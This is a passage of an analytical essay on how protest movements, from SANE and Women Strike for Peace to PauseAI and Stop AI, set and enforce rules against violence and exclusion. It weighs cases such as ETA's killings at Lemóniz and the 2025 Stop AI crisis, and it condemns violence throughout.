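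Senator Thomas Dodd of the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee immediately accused SANE of letting communists infiltrate it. SANE replied that it resented Congress's intrusion and could enforce its own principles, but it then did much of what Dodd wanted. *The Peace Movement in America* (Glazer, 1961) quotes the new rule, which said SANE would not welcome people who were "not free because of party discipline or political allegiance" to judge totalitarian countries by the same standards as other countries. More than fifty local groups in New York had to apply for new charters that included the rule.

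The rule didn't mention the Communist Party, and it covered people who had never joined. Glazer thought SANE had few party members and that its larger problem was Soviet sympathisers. They put off anti-communists who might otherwise have worked for disarmament, and made influential politicians suspicious of the movement. But applying the rule to them meant deciding whether a volunteer's kind words about Cuba were her own opinion.

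About half of the New York groups refused the new charters or were expected to, and some formed a rival network. Three people resigned from SANE's national boards and sponsoring committees, including the chemist Linus Pauling, its most famous scientist, and Robert Gilmore of the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation. The pacifist A. J. Muste also opposed an alliance with communists, but he was bitter that some of SANE's leaders had met a member of Dodd's staff. He thought a group that stated its position plainly would deter most communists and might change the minds of the rest.

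Glazer thought the most serious harm from the purge was the loss of young people and radical pacifists. He approved of the purge and was active in an allied peace group, so he had no reason to exaggerate the damage. He thought SANE could now recruit politically experienced people who had previously refused to waste time explaining why they wouldn't work with communists.

The accusations continued anyway. In March 1961 Senator James Eastland, who chaired Dodd's subcommittee, alleged infiltration, citing 24 witnesses from secret hearings. Nine of them had chaired local SANE groups in New York and had refused to answer questions about communism, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Back SANE Against Eastland*. SANE's political director gave a good answer, that it had ended the New York groups' charters the previous November, but in doing so conceded that there had been something to clear up.

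### Norman Cousins between Kennedy and Khrushchev

Two years after the purge, Cousins, one of SANE's leaders, had access to heads of government that few campaigners get. According to the historian Lawrence Wittner's *Looking Back*, he met President Kennedy in November 1962, before a trip to Moscow, and agreed to tell the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that Kennedy wanted a treaty banning nuclear tests. He talked with Khrushchev alone for more than three hours that December.

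The negotiations then stalled over how many inspections each side would allow. In March 1963 Kennedy saw Cousins privately for 80 minutes and asked him to go back. Cousins spent six hours with an angry Khrushchev in April and persuaded him that the dispute was an honest misunderstanding. On his return he urged Kennedy to give a speech proposing an end to the Cold War, and Kennedy's speechwriter used Cousins's draft. Kennedy gave the speech in June, and negotiators agreed in July to ban tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Cousins then ran the public campaign for the treaty, which the Senate approved 80 to 19.

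SANE may have gained this access by expelling its communists. Kennedy would have taken a large political risk by sending Moscow a private message through the head of a group that had ignored a senator's charge of communist infiltration. He also needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, which included Dodd and Eastland.

But Cousins had powerful friends before the purge. In 1956 he had helped persuade Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president, to make nuclear testing a campaign issue. His first trip to see Khrushchev came about because Pope John XXIII wanted better relations with the Soviet Union. Wittner explains the diplomacy without mentioning the purge. The purge may have removed an obstacle, but there is no direct evidence that it won access to policymakers.

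Historians also disagree about how much Cousins's access achieved. Wittner calls his role critical. Pietrobon (2016) thinks earlier scholars overlooked an important role, but also describes Cousins's part as small. Paradowski (2022), in *SANE (National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy)*, lists the hearings and the loss of prominent members among the reasons SANE's influence declined, but credits the group with helping to get the treaty through the Senate.

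Glazer had argued in 1961 that scientists, rather than public opinion, were moving the government towards disarmament, and he cited Kennedy's choice of Jerome Wiesner as science adviser. Wiesner later gave much of the credit for the treaty to SANE, Pauling and a group called Women Strike for Peace, according to the historian Amy Swerdlow, who had been active in that group. If he was right, the president was influenced by both Pauling, who had resigned over the exclusion rule, and Women Strike for Peace, which refused to adopt one.

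### Women Strike for Peace refuses

Dagmar Wilson, an illustrator of children's books, started Women Strike for Peace in 1961 because she feared that fallout from nuclear tests would harm her children. The Nation's *Remembering Dagmar Wilson*, an affectionate account by another participant, says that 50,000 women in 60 cities joined the group's first one-day strike that November. Wilson considered communism a "stuffy old doctrine" but would not screen anyone for their political views.

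In December 1962 the House Committee on Un-American Activities, which investigated alleged subversion, held three days of hearings on the group. It summoned 14 of the women, and nearly 100 others asked the chairman to call them too, according to Infinite Women. The committee's official record, *Communist Activities in the Peace Movement* (1963), says the purpose was to find out whether communists had enough influence on the peace movement to affect national security. Clyde Doyle, who led the hearings, began by saying that not everyone who campaigned for peace was a communist.

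The first witness was a New York lawyer who had let two Soviet employees of the United Nations help fund his election campaign while he reported everything to the FBI. The only obvious connection between his story and Women Strike for Peace was that the Soviet employees had wanted him to talk about peace.

The committee found some reasons for suspicion. Blanche Posner, who ran the New York office, refused to say whether she was a communist, citing her constitutional right not to incriminate herself. Lyla Hoffman said she had not belonged to the Communist Party for more than five years, which suggested that she once had. Neither answer showed that the party controlled the group. An innocent person could also have good reason to refuse, since answering might lead to questions about her friends.

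Wilson testified last. The committee's lawyer, Alfred Nittle, kept asking her whose idea each demonstration had been, hoping to show that the New York women were in charge. She said that "nobody controls anybody" and she wished she had thought of sending 51 women to the disarmament conference in Geneva. When he asked whether she had coordinated protests in 58 cities, she said this was hard to explain to "the masculine mind" and that there had been 60.

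Her answers were funny, but the group's loose organisation also helped her. To show that communists have captured a movement, an investigator needs to find an office or a chain of command they could have taken over. Women Strike for Peace had no formal membership and, Wilson said, no headquarters. This would also have made it hard for the group to expel anyone, even if it had wanted to.

Supporters filled the room with flowers, babies and pushchairs, and one headline read "Peace Gals Make Red Hunters Look Silly". The FBI kept collecting files about the group but never managed to show that it was subversive.

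The hearing shows that a group could refuse to exclude communists and come out of a congressional investigation with its reputation intact, perhaps even improved, but not that SANE could have done the same in 1960. In December 1962 the Cuban missile crisis had just brought the world close to nuclear war, so mothers who worried about the bomb no longer seemed eccentric. The women also insisted on hats and gloves at demonstrations, and they made the congressmen look like bullies. SANE, a committee of middle-aged editors and pacifists, could not easily have copied them.

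The two groups also wanted different things from officials. Cousins needed a president's personal trust, while Wilson needed thousands of women to turn up. Kennedy never sent Wilson to Moscow, but that may have had nothing to do with her refusal to exclude communists, since she had not spent years among presidential candidates. Both groups supported the treaty, so its success doesn't show which had the better policy on communists.

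Neither case shows how officials would treat a group that refused to exclude violent people. A communist who handed out SANE's leaflets did no physical harm, and many Americans considered his politics his own business, but few people think that way about a member who owns a firebomb. A ban on violence is also easier to apply fairly, because a group can judge what people do or threaten, whereas SANE had to guess at members' loyalties.

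### The nuclear plant at Lemóniz

Some advocates of nonviolence argue that violence never achieves its aims, in which case a movement loses nothing by giving it up. The hardest case for this argument is a nuclear power plant at Lemóniz, on Spain's Basque coast. Hundreds of thousands of people opposed it peacefully, an armed group killed people who worked on it, and the plant never opened.

Construction of the plant's two reactors began in 1972, under the dictator Francisco Franco, less than 40 kilometres from Bilbao. Opposition to the plant grew quickly after Franco died in 1975. More than 150,000 people marched in Bilbao in the summer of 1977, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database. *25 Years ago*, published by the anti-nuclear information service WISE, reports a march of similar size on March 12, 1978, and a bomb at the plant five days later.

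The bomb, planted by ETA, killed two workers. ETA wanted an independent Basque state and killed more than 800 people over its history. A third worker died in an attack in 1979. In January 1981 ETA kidnapped the plant's chief engineer, José María Ryan, and demanded that the owners demolish the plant within a week. A large crowd marched through Bilbao to ask for his release, but ETA killed him on February 6.

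Work stopped, and employees who had received threats stayed away for more than a year. In March 1982 the plant's owner, the private utility Iberduero, agreed to let the Basque regional government manage it. On May 5, the day the new public management company formally came into being, ETA murdered Ángel Pascual, the project's director. The Christian Science Monitor's *Spanish nuclear power plant short-circuited by Basque terrorists* reported that the regional and national governments both vowed to carry on.

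According to Arozamena Ayala's *Lemoniz Nuclear Power Plant*, the remaining workers scattered, and the national government took over the project by decree that September. Felipe González's Socialists won the election the following month and never restarted the project. In 1984 they halted work on five unfinished reactors across Spain, including both at Lemóniz, and a decade later the state abandoned all five.

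### Did ETA stop the plant?

Fernández, Cuevas and Vergara (2021), in *Controversia nuclear en España*, find no agreement among scholars about ETA's influence. There is good evidence for the economic explanation. Demand for electricity had fallen, and borrowing for a project that could take ten years had become very expensive. Spain at one time planned more than 35 reactors, but only about ten ever ran, and Fernández and colleagues count terrorism as a factor only at Lemóniz. Utilities in other countries were also abandoning reactors. Seabrook in New Hampshire, the target of the strictly nonviolent Clamshell Alliance, opened with one reactor instead of two.

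González later said he had imposed the halt because of safety and radioactive waste. His explanation is weak evidence against ETA's influence, since few prime ministers would admit that terrorists had changed their energy policy.

A second explanation gives the peaceful movement most of the credit, holding that the Basque public had rejected the plant so widely that it could not have operated and that ETA only delayed it. But the peaceful movement had not stopped the project by early 1982. The national government had refused to allow a referendum, and the regional government had just agreed to run the plant. The Auñamendi Eusko Entziklopedia, a Basque encyclopedia, concludes that violence achieved what popular pressure had not.

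The delay probably mattered more than this second explanation, falling demand, suggests. When ETA killed Ryan, the plant was "practically finished", according to The Christian Science Monitor. Another Spanish reactor, Almaraz I, started up that year. If work at Lemóniz had continued, its first reactor could well have been producing electricity by 1984, and a halt to construction would not have affected it. The Socialists also allowed two other unfinished reactors, Trillo I and Vandellós II, to be completed. Falling demand explains why they cancelled some reactors, but not why they included Lemóniz, which had been so close to opening.

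ETA's killings therefore probably helped to stop the Lemóniz nuclear plant, though they might not have done so without the recession, the change of government and the huge peaceful opposition. Even if the plant had opened, González might have closed it, since most local people hated it. But the nearly finished plant stood idle from the week ETA killed its chief engineer, which is evidence against the claim that violence always fails.

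The case would be hard to copy. ETA was a disciplined underground organisation that could threaten the same workforce for years, and its target was a fixed site that needed several hundred workers every day. Even so, it stopped only two reactors, while Spain's other plants kept running. A movement that wants to stop a technology everywhere therefore has a much harder task. ETA also attacked the builders of a motorway at Leizarán, and the authorities changed the route. But when it later attacked a high-speed railway project, murdering the businessman Inaxio Uria in 2008, construction continued.

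### What the killings did to peaceful opponents

The peaceful opponents of Lemóniz got the outcome they wanted, but their movement suffered badly. Ryan's murder led to the first general strike called against ETA. Javier Olaberri, a member of the Basque parliament who opposed the plant, said that anti-nuclear campaigners had never been in a worse position to defend their ideas. He accused ETA of using one of the few still-effective popular struggles as cover for an armed campaign that had lost its direction.

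The movement was already divided, with some activists growing closer to ETA and others rejecting its methods. Fernández and colleagues say that Herri Batasuna, a party of the radical nationalist left, absorbed much of the movement during the 1980s. By then, Basques who disliked both nuclear power and terrorism had few political options. Opponents of ETA also found it hard to unite. After Pascual's murder, the regional government called a demonstration under a slogan that condemned terrorism without naming ETA, and the parties marched separately.

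A package bomb outside an Iberduero shop in Rentería also gravely injured a child, Alberto Muñagorri. When ETA blew up the company's transformers, most of the people who lost power had no part in the dispute either. Any account of what violence achieved at Lemóniz has to include these people as well as the five killed for working on the plant.

### What OpenAI said after the attack on Altman's home

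If violence discredits a movement with officials, AI safety advocates should have lost ground in Washington after someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home in April 2026. OpenAI encouraged people to connect the attack with the movement's language. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, told the *San Francisco Standard* that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences".

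*OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Lehane criticised two groups. One expects AI to give everybody a life of leisure in a beachside home. The other, which he called "doomers", he said has "a very, very negative and dark view of humanity". He thought the industry should do more to explain how AI would benefit people and their families.

This was milder than what Dodd had asked of SANE. Dodd wanted the group to expel particular people, while Lehane wanted a large and disorganised set of critics to change their tone. A group can prove that it has expelled someone, but nobody can prove that a whole movement has become less gloomy, so an opponent can repeat Lehane's demand indefinitely.

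Altman wrote on the day of the attack that fear of AI was justified and that everyone should "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* replied that he had used such rhetoric for a decade. In 2015 he had called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The column also pointed out that Altman recommended the democratic process while his company lobbied against AI laws in California and Europe. It argued that people who think they can control AI companies by voting are less likely to turn to violence. Its author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI.

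These statements show how a company with a great deal to lose from regulation wanted people to understand the attack, but not whether any official agreed. A senator who already opposed regulation might have welcomed Lehane's argument, while one who supported regulation might have discounted the argument because of the company's interest.

### Congress and the midterm elections

Eight months later, AI safety did not look discredited. By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law.

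Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make companies get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Such a limit is close to what the marchers outside Anthropic's office wanted in March. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is weaker, with no binding federal safety standards.

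The November elections also went well for the movement's allies. The AI industry's campaign groups were well funded, and one network, Leading the Future, claimed by the spring to have raised $140 million. But Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged that these groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well. It said strong legislation had become much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

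These results rule out the most extreme version of the prediction, in which one firebomb makes policymakers in Washington avoid AI safety for years. They can't show that the attack did no harm, because nobody knows what would have happened without it. Suppose 40 members of Congress supported strong regulation in March and 120 would have supported it by December without the attack, but the attack dissuaded 20 of the potential new supporters. Observers would see support rise from 40 to 100 and conclude that the attack had made no difference, when it had actually prevented a quarter of the movement's gains. The attack could also have helped, by convincing some members that ignoring public anger about AI had become dangerous.

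Too much else changed between April and December. According to the law firm WilmerHale, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres. Days before the attack, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model that could find unknown security flaws in decades-old software. Any of these could have persuaded a legislator who had never heard of PauseAI to support regulation.

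The election is also weak evidence because Democrats won both houses by wide margins, so a campaign group that mostly supported Democrats would have done well whatever it stood for. According to Transformer, AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Groups that give money to candidates also tend to back likely winners.

### What polls can and cannot add

Surveys from around the time of the attack show that the public was already uneasy about AI. In an NBC News poll, 26% of voters had a positive view of AI and 46% a negative one. In another survey, cited by Platformer, most voters thought AI was advancing too quickly and that superintelligence would be mostly harmful. Politicians therefore had reasons to support regulation whatever they thought of AI safety groups. The published results cover opinions of the technology but not of the people who warn about it.

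Some people online reacted to the attack with delight. Transformer contrasted the AI safety advocates who quickly condemned it with Instagram users who asked how to contribute to the suspect's bail. These comments don't show what most voters thought, since people who are pleased by a firebombing are more likely to joke about it online than people who are appalled. A congressional aide who read them might have concluded that the organised movement was the calmer part of the opposition to AI, or might not have distinguished the movement from the commenters.

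Advocates also disagree about whose trust they most need. The commentator Anton Leicht thinks the movement relies mainly on its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, replies that Congress will act on AI regardless and that the organised groups that take part will shape the law. Violence threatens Leicht's strategy more directly, because it depends on a few officials who can quietly stop answering experts' e-mails. McCoy's strategy depends on large numbers of voters, most of whom worry about jobs or their children and may never connect those concerns with an attack by a man who feared human extinction.

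A public statement by a legislator who turned against a bill because of the attack would be better evidence than any of this, but officials who avoid a group seldom announce it. Researchers could instead ask advocacy groups for their records of meetings with congressional offices in the months before and after April 2026. Federal lobbying reports would not be enough, because they list the chamber a lobbyist contacted but not the member. If groups that warn of extinction lost meetings while groups that campaign about children and chatbots did not, the attack would be a likely cause, since most other events that year should have affected both. The result would apply only to an attack that injured nobody, and officials might react very differently to a murder.

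## Rules against violence: how movements set and enforce them

A movement that could lose allies in government over one attack has good reason to stop its own people from committing one. Most protest groups that warn of catastrophe have a nonviolence rule, meaning a stated ban on violence and any definitions, training and penalties that support it. These rules range from a sentence on a website to material that takes hours to learn.

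### When a rule becomes a norm

In *The Grammar of Society* (2006) and later work, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that members of a group follow only if they believe that most of the others follow it, and that most of the others think they should follow it too and may punish them if they don't. A norm against violence matters for people whose restraint depends partly on those around them. Someone who would never hurt anybody, whatever their friends did, has a moral conviction and doesn't need the norm.

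Members can learn what they ought to do from a written rule, but they learn whether others obey it by watching them. In a 2009 experiment, Bicchieri and Erte Xiao asked people to divide money with a stranger after telling them what earlier participants had done or had thought was right. When the two conflicted, people's choices depended more on what they believed others had done. Sharing money in a laboratory differs greatly from political violence, but the result suggests that a group weakens its rule whenever it ignores a breach.

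Stop AI has had a policy of nonviolence since it was founded in 2024, and later said it did not permit "even joking about violence". But according to Techdirt, one of its two founders, Guido Reichstadter, wrote in September 2024 that if people treated the developers of human-level AI with a caution proportional to the danger, "many would have a bullet put through their head". He threatened nobody in particular and may only have wanted to convey how serious the danger was. He remained a leading organiser for most of another year, and a newcomer who had read both statements could reasonably have concluded that the rule didn't apply to founders.

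### Why insiders can do this better than the police

In 1996 the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin asked why neighbouring ethnic groups fight much less often than their grievances would suggest. In their mathematical model, people deal with members of their own group and of another, and anyone can gain in the short run by cheating. People can't tell members of the other group apart, so when one of them cheats, they can only punish his whole group, but his own group knows who he is and how he has behaved before.

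In Fearon and Laitin's model, peace between groups can last in two ways. Each group can retaliate against everyone on the other side for any offence, so that fear of a feud deters offences. Or the victim's group can ignore the offence and trust the offender's own group to punish him, which is called in-group policing. In-group policing is safer because a single crime or misunderstanding doesn't start a feud, but it works only if outsiders don't punish the whole group. Activists have less reason to report a dangerous colleague if the public and the police will treat them all as suspects anyway.

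Punishment is the weaker half of in-group policing for a movement that warns of catastrophe. Suppose a person gains *g* from breaking the rules, his group would catch him with probability *q*, and he would lose *L* if punished. The threat deters him only if *qL* is greater than *g*. Insiders have a high *q*, but *g* is enormous for someone who thinks violence would save everybody he loves, and the worst a protest group can do is expel him. Sam Kirchner, Stop AI's other founder, said on a podcast in 2024 that he was "willing to DIE for this". He was talking about protests that would get him arrested, but losing his membership would hardly frighten a person who felt that way about violence. His colleagues' main advantage in policing him was that they could see him changing.

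### Training at Seabrook

Opponents of the nuclear plant at Seabrook founded the Clamshell Alliance in 1976. They planned a mass occupation of the site for the following spring and required everyone to attend nonviolence training first. Trainees acted out arrests and confrontations, and joined "affinity groups" of roughly 10 to 20 people who would stay together on the site. The guidelines banned weapons, damage to property and running, and everyone had to sit down if a confrontation began. The occupation did not turn violent, though police arrested 1,414 people in May 1977 and many of them spent up to two weeks in National Guard armouries.

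The training created the expectations in Bicchieri's definition, because each person had watched the others practise the rule and knew that they expected the same of him. The small groups also made in-group policing possible. A stranger who arrived with a brick would have had no group to stand with, and a member who lost his temper would have been among a dozen acquaintances who could restrain him.

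The alliance later split over whether to cut a fence. In 1978 state officials offered it a legal rally on the site, and its coordinating committee accepted without the consensus that members expected. About 20,000 people came, but those who had wanted another occupation felt cheated. The site was now fenced, so they would have to cut the wire to occupy it. Supporters argued that cutting a fence hurts nobody. Opponents said it was damage to property, which the guidelines forbade, and feared that it would lead to fights with the police.

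The supporters formed the Coalition for Direct Action at Seabrook. In October 1979 a crowd of perhaps 2,000 tried to get through the fence, and police and soldiers drove them back with tear gas and clubs. Both factions considered themselves nonviolent, and neither wanted to injure anyone. The alliance had written a clear rule for an open site, but once the site had a fence, its members could not agree on the rule's purpose.

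### Earth First! gives up tree spiking

Earth First! had no membership list, so its activists could not expel anybody. A co-founder, Dave Foreman, had co-edited a sabotage manual that explained how to spike trees. In May 1987 a saw at a mill in Cloverdale, California, hit a spike in a log, and the broken blade shattered the jaw of George Alexander, a 23-year-old worker. Prosecutors never charged anyone. Judi Bari, an Earth First! organiser in northern California, later wrote that the main suspect was a landowner with no connection to the group. But the group had promoted tree spiking, which gave people a reason to blame it even if none of its activists had placed the spike.

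The renunciation did not come until three years later. Bari wanted timber workers to join environmentalists against the companies that were cutting down the last old redwoods. In March 1990 Gene Lawhorn, a millworker from Oregon, told her in public that this was impossible unless Earth First! gave up spiking. She agreed, and within weeks activists from northern California and southern Oregon formally renounced it. They also adopted a nonviolence code and trained participants for the mass protests they were about to hold in the redwoods that summer.

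Some Earth First! activists elsewhere opposed the decision, and nobody could force them to accept it. But after the announcement, an activist who spiked a tree in the region could no longer assume that other members approved. He knew that the best-known local organisers would condemn him, and that he would be wrecking their alliance with the millworkers. The timing suggests that the organisers changed the rule because they needed the trust of people whom spikes could injure. Alexander's injury alone had not led them to change it.

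The new rule did not protect Bari from suspicion. In May 1990 a bomb exploded under the seat of her car in Oakland and badly injured her. Police arrested her and her passenger, Darryl Cherney, on the theory that they were knowingly carrying the bomb. Prosecutors filed no charges, and in 2002 a jury awarded $4.4 million for violations of the pair's civil rights.

### PauseAI makes the law its limit

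PauseAI avoids the argument about fences by banning all illegal activity. Volunteers in its American organisation sign an agreement to remain nonviolent and obey the law. Before a protest, the organisers consult the authorities, inspect the signs and turn away any with words or images that might suggest violence, such as blood. They also ban figurative language that somebody could mistake for a threat, and assign a volunteer to keep the pavement clear. The group described these rules in a statement reproduced with WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices following alleged*.

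| Group | Peaceful lawbreaking | Damage to property | Who had to follow the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamshell Alliance, 1977 | Allowed, including trespass | Banned | Everyone in the occupation, after training |
| Earth First! in northern California, 1990 | Allowed | Tree spiking renounced | Nobody formally, since there were no members |
| PauseAI | Banned | Banned | Volunteers, who sign an agreement in the United States |
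| Stop AI | Allowed, including blocking doors | Banned | Members and organisers |

A rule that members must obey the law is relatively easy to apply. A volunteer can usually find out whether an act is a crime, a reporter can check whether police have arrested anyone, and members don't have to debate what counts as property. But legality is a poor guide to how threatening an act is. An illegal sit-in may frighten nobody, and a speech praising a murderer can be legal, which is why PauseAI also needs rules on language. A group that promises to obey the law loses a tactic each time a government bans another form of protest.

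The strict rule also drove people out. Kirchner met Reichstadter through PauseAI, and both wanted to use civil disobedience, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026). Holly Elmore told Goldman that she "kicked them out" over their plans to break the law, and they founded Stop AI. PauseAI could then truthfully say that nobody at its protests chained themselves to a door. But the two men most eager for confrontation now set the rules of their own small group, where fewer cautious colleagues could argue with them.

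### Stop AI and Sam Kirchner

Stop AI had about four full-time members and 15 part-time volunteers. Its members barricaded OpenAI's doors and accepted arrest as part of the plan. They intended to argue in court that they had broken the law to prevent a greater harm, a defence known as necessity. A person could use the same reasoning to excuse much worse acts, so the group needed its ban on violence to limit its members' actions.

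None of the group's organisers had a day job. Matthew Hall, who goes by Yakko, told KALW (2026) in October 2025 that they argued and fought because they were stressed and agreed on little except the danger. Reichstadter had left in August amid internal disputes, according to UnHerd. In late October the group elected Hall leader. He and others wanted a more hopeful message than Kirchner did.

The account of what happened next comes mostly from Hall and another organiser, Wynd Kaufmyn. Kirchner has not given his side, and no court has tested their account. On Sunday, November 16, Kirchner quarrelled with the others over the wording for a demonstration and left the meeting. That evening he allegedly demanded the group's money from Hall, who refused because he worried about what Kirchner might buy. Hall says Kirchner then punched him several times in the head. Kaufmyn did not see this, but went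 with Hall to hospital, where staff examined him for concussion.

The next morning, by Hall's account, Kirchner was apologetic but exasperated by the movement's slow progress, and said, "The nonviolence ship has sailed for me." Members called the San Francisco police, but nothing came of the call. For the next few days they dealt with the matter privately. The group later said that Kirchner accepted responsibility and agreed to publicly acknowledge what he had done. Members did not think he had a weapon or posed an immediate threat, and were still in contact with him on Thursday evening.

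Before dawn on Friday, November 21, Kirchner posted that he was no longer part of Stop AI. He then missed a court hearing over one of the blockades, and the judge issued a warrant for his arrest. Members went to his flat in West Oakland and found it unlocked and empty, with his laptop and phone still there. They contacted the police again and warned security staff at the major AI companies. At least one AI safety advocate outside the group also called the companies.

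Shortly before 11 that morning, police received an emergency call about a man making threats near OpenAI's offices. WIRED reported that in a recording of the police radio, a dispatcher named a suspect and said he might have bought weapons. OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors, and to take off their badges and avoid clothing with the company's logo when they left. A senior member of its security team wrote that there was no sign of an active threat.

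Accounts differ on how dangerous Kirchner was. Techdirt relays a newspaper report that callers told police he had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people", but Stop AI said the next day that it knew of no specific threat. According to City Journal, the group said Hall had refused to let Kirchner buy a weapon with its funds. In its statement, the group said only that Hall had refused him the money and afterwards feared that he might get a weapon. City Journal also noted that it was unclear whether the man in the emergency call was Kirchner.

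Kirchner's colleagues made several of the calls to the police, so the lockdown may have been partly a response to their warnings. Many people will remember that a Stop AI leader shut down OpenAI's offices, but they are less likely to hear that the group's members helped raise the alarm, as a working nonviolence rule should lead them to do.

In its statement of November 22, the group announced that it had expelled Kirchner. It also appealed to him, saying that to its knowledge he had not yet "crossed a line you can't come back from", and ended with a promise never to pause and to win. One reader thought this promise was badly misjudged on a day when hundreds of people feared for their safety. The remark about the line deserves more sympathy, because the group was trying to reach a man who might have been dangerous to himself or others, and he would have been harder to talk down if he thought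 he had nothing left to lose.

In April 2026, after the attack on Sam Altman's home, Stop AI said that it had removed both founders in 2025, that its current leaders were deeply committed to nonviolence, and that it "has always adhered to nonviolent activism". By then five people shared the leadership. The alleged assault and Reichstadter's post about bullets make the word "always" harder to accept than the assurance about current leaders. A group can sincerely hold a policy that one of its founders broke, but it would be more believable if it acknowledged the breach.

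Kirchner was still missing that summer. Kahan (2026), writing in Hebrew for the Israeli news site ynet, described an industry anxiously following his unexplained disappearance. Kahan drew on a *Wall Street Journal* report, and the report's title and opening appear in Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'* (2026). On the day Kahan's article appeared, a website known for disputing climate science published Worrall's *The ship may have sailed on nonviolence* (2026), whose headline comes from a quotation.

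The quotation probably comes from the *Journal*, but the headline does not name a speaker. The quotation closely resembles words Hall attributed to Kirchner in November 2025. If it is a version of that remark, one man said it in a crisis, shortly before his group expelled him. If another activist said it in 2026, it would be evidence that someone besides Kirchner was abandoning nonviolence. Readers who saw only the headline could easily have taken it for the whole movement's view.

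### When to call the police

Stop AI had a rule against violence but seemingly no agreed point at which members had to warn outsiders about a friend who might become violent, so it had to improvise. California law offers a model. After a student murdered Tatiana Tarasoff in 1969, the state's highest court ruled that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence to another person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Activists have no such duty, but they could adopt a similar test.

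By Monday, November 17, the members believed that Kirchner had used force, given up on nonviolence and asked for money but wouldn't say why. He also had an obvious target in OpenAI, whose offices he knew well. That was reason enough to warn the company, even if they thought an attack unlikely. If they put the chance of a killing at 1%, they should have made the call as long as they would accept 99 false alarms to prevent one death. Most people would accept that when a false alarm means an anxious afternoon for a company.

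Calling the police is also risky because armed officers at the door can make a crisis worse for a man in distress. A company's security team can watch its own entrances without confronting him. The members called the police that Monday but apparently didn't tell the companies until Friday, when they no longer knew where he was. He had apologised by then, so the delay was harder to see as a mistake than it is now. If the members had agreed on a test beforehand, they would not have had to judge their friend's sincerity.

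### Can an open movement control who joins?

Critics of nonviolence rules point out that anyone can call themselves an activist. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* warns that as a movement broadens its appeal, it inevitably loses control over what individuals do in its name. The man later accused of attacking Altman's home had joined PauseAI's public server, and PauseAI had no way to vet him first.

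Rules against violence can't stop attacks by strangers, because a group can't enforce its rules on people it has never met. In a movement with millions of sympathisers, most people will be strangers to the group. But a group can still control who speaks for it, holds its money and joins its protests. The Clamshell Alliance needed to vet only the people who wanted to join its occupation, not every opponent of nuclear power in New England.

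Kirchner's case also shows that vetting newcomers would not have been enough. He was a founder, and his friends believed him when he said he was committed to nonviolence. Hall, whom members had elected weeks before, could refuse him the money. If Kirchner had still led the group and held its funds, nobody could have refused him. Founders are the hardest people to discipline, so a group needs to decide before a crisis who can suspend a founder.

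### Does expulsion remove the last restraint?

A man who belongs to a nonviolent group has colleagues who notice his moods and friends whose respect he wants to keep. If the group expels him, he may lose these ties and gain a grievance. In a 2018 paper, the psychologists Andrew Hales and Kipling Williams reported that people who had just been left out of an online ball game became more open to joining extreme groups. Losing one's friends and purpose is far worse than being ignored in a game, so expulsion could have a much stronger effect, though few people who feel rejected ever hurt anyone.

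Kirchner disappeared within days of the break with his group, which fits this worry. But by Hall's account he had already used violence and renounced nonviolence while he was still a member, so membership had not restrained him enough. Keeping him would also have shown other members that a founder could punch a colleague and stay. No one can know whether he would have been safer inside the group. There is also no evidence that he attacked anyone afterwards, so his case can't show that expulsion caused violence.

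The objection bears more on how to expel people than on whether to do it. A group can take away an attacker's role, money and access to meetings on the day of the assault while one trusted friend keeps calling him. Stop AI tried something like this until Thursday evening. An adviser to the group later wrote that he felt responsible for not realising how far Kirchner might go, which suggests that staying in contact needs someone with more experience than a tired fellow activist.

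PauseAI expelled Stop AI's founders, who had attacked nobody, for wanting to break the law peacefully, and they responded by starting a more confrontational group. A movement that expels people for civil disobedience protects its reputation but may concentrate its most impatient members in one group. It could reduce that risk by staying in touch with the new group, but PauseAI said it had not worked with Stop AI since it was founded. This distance protected PauseAI in November 2025, when reporters wanted to know which group Kirchner belonged to, but it also made PauseAI less likely to notice trouble.

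### What repeated failure does to protesters

Kirchner reportedly complained that nonviolence wasn't working. Psychologists have studied this kind of disappointment with a model called DIME, named after four possible responses. Protesters may give up on the cause (disidentify) or change tactics (innovate). They may also come to see the cause as a more serious moral matter (moralise) and work harder for it (energise).

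*Repeated and incontrovertible collective action failure leads to protester disengagement and radicalisation* (Thomas, Ye and colleagues, 2024) draws on nine experiments with 1,663 people, about causes that included the environment, immigration and abortion. Participants imagined having taken either conventional or radical action, then learned that their movement had succeeded or failed. Failure made people more likely to give up, especially if they had imagined acting radically. It also increased support for radical tactics, and people whose conventional methods had failed were more inclined to try something new.

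The researchers used these results to build a computer simulation of a protest movement. In each round, an authority announces that the latest protest has succeeded or failed. A simulated protester can reinterpret a failure as a success, either alone or because enough of his contacts do. He stays active unless his urge to give up exceeds the average of his other three scores, and he switches between conventional and radical tactics if his urge to innovate exceeds the average of the remaining two scores.

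Thomas and colleagues found that a moderate movement survived when the authority was responsive and protesters could find some success in their setbacks. After repeated and undeniable failure, people stopped protesting but became willing to use radical methods if they ever returned. This "latent radicalism", as they call it, means that a movement that has gone quiet may be less peaceful than it looks.

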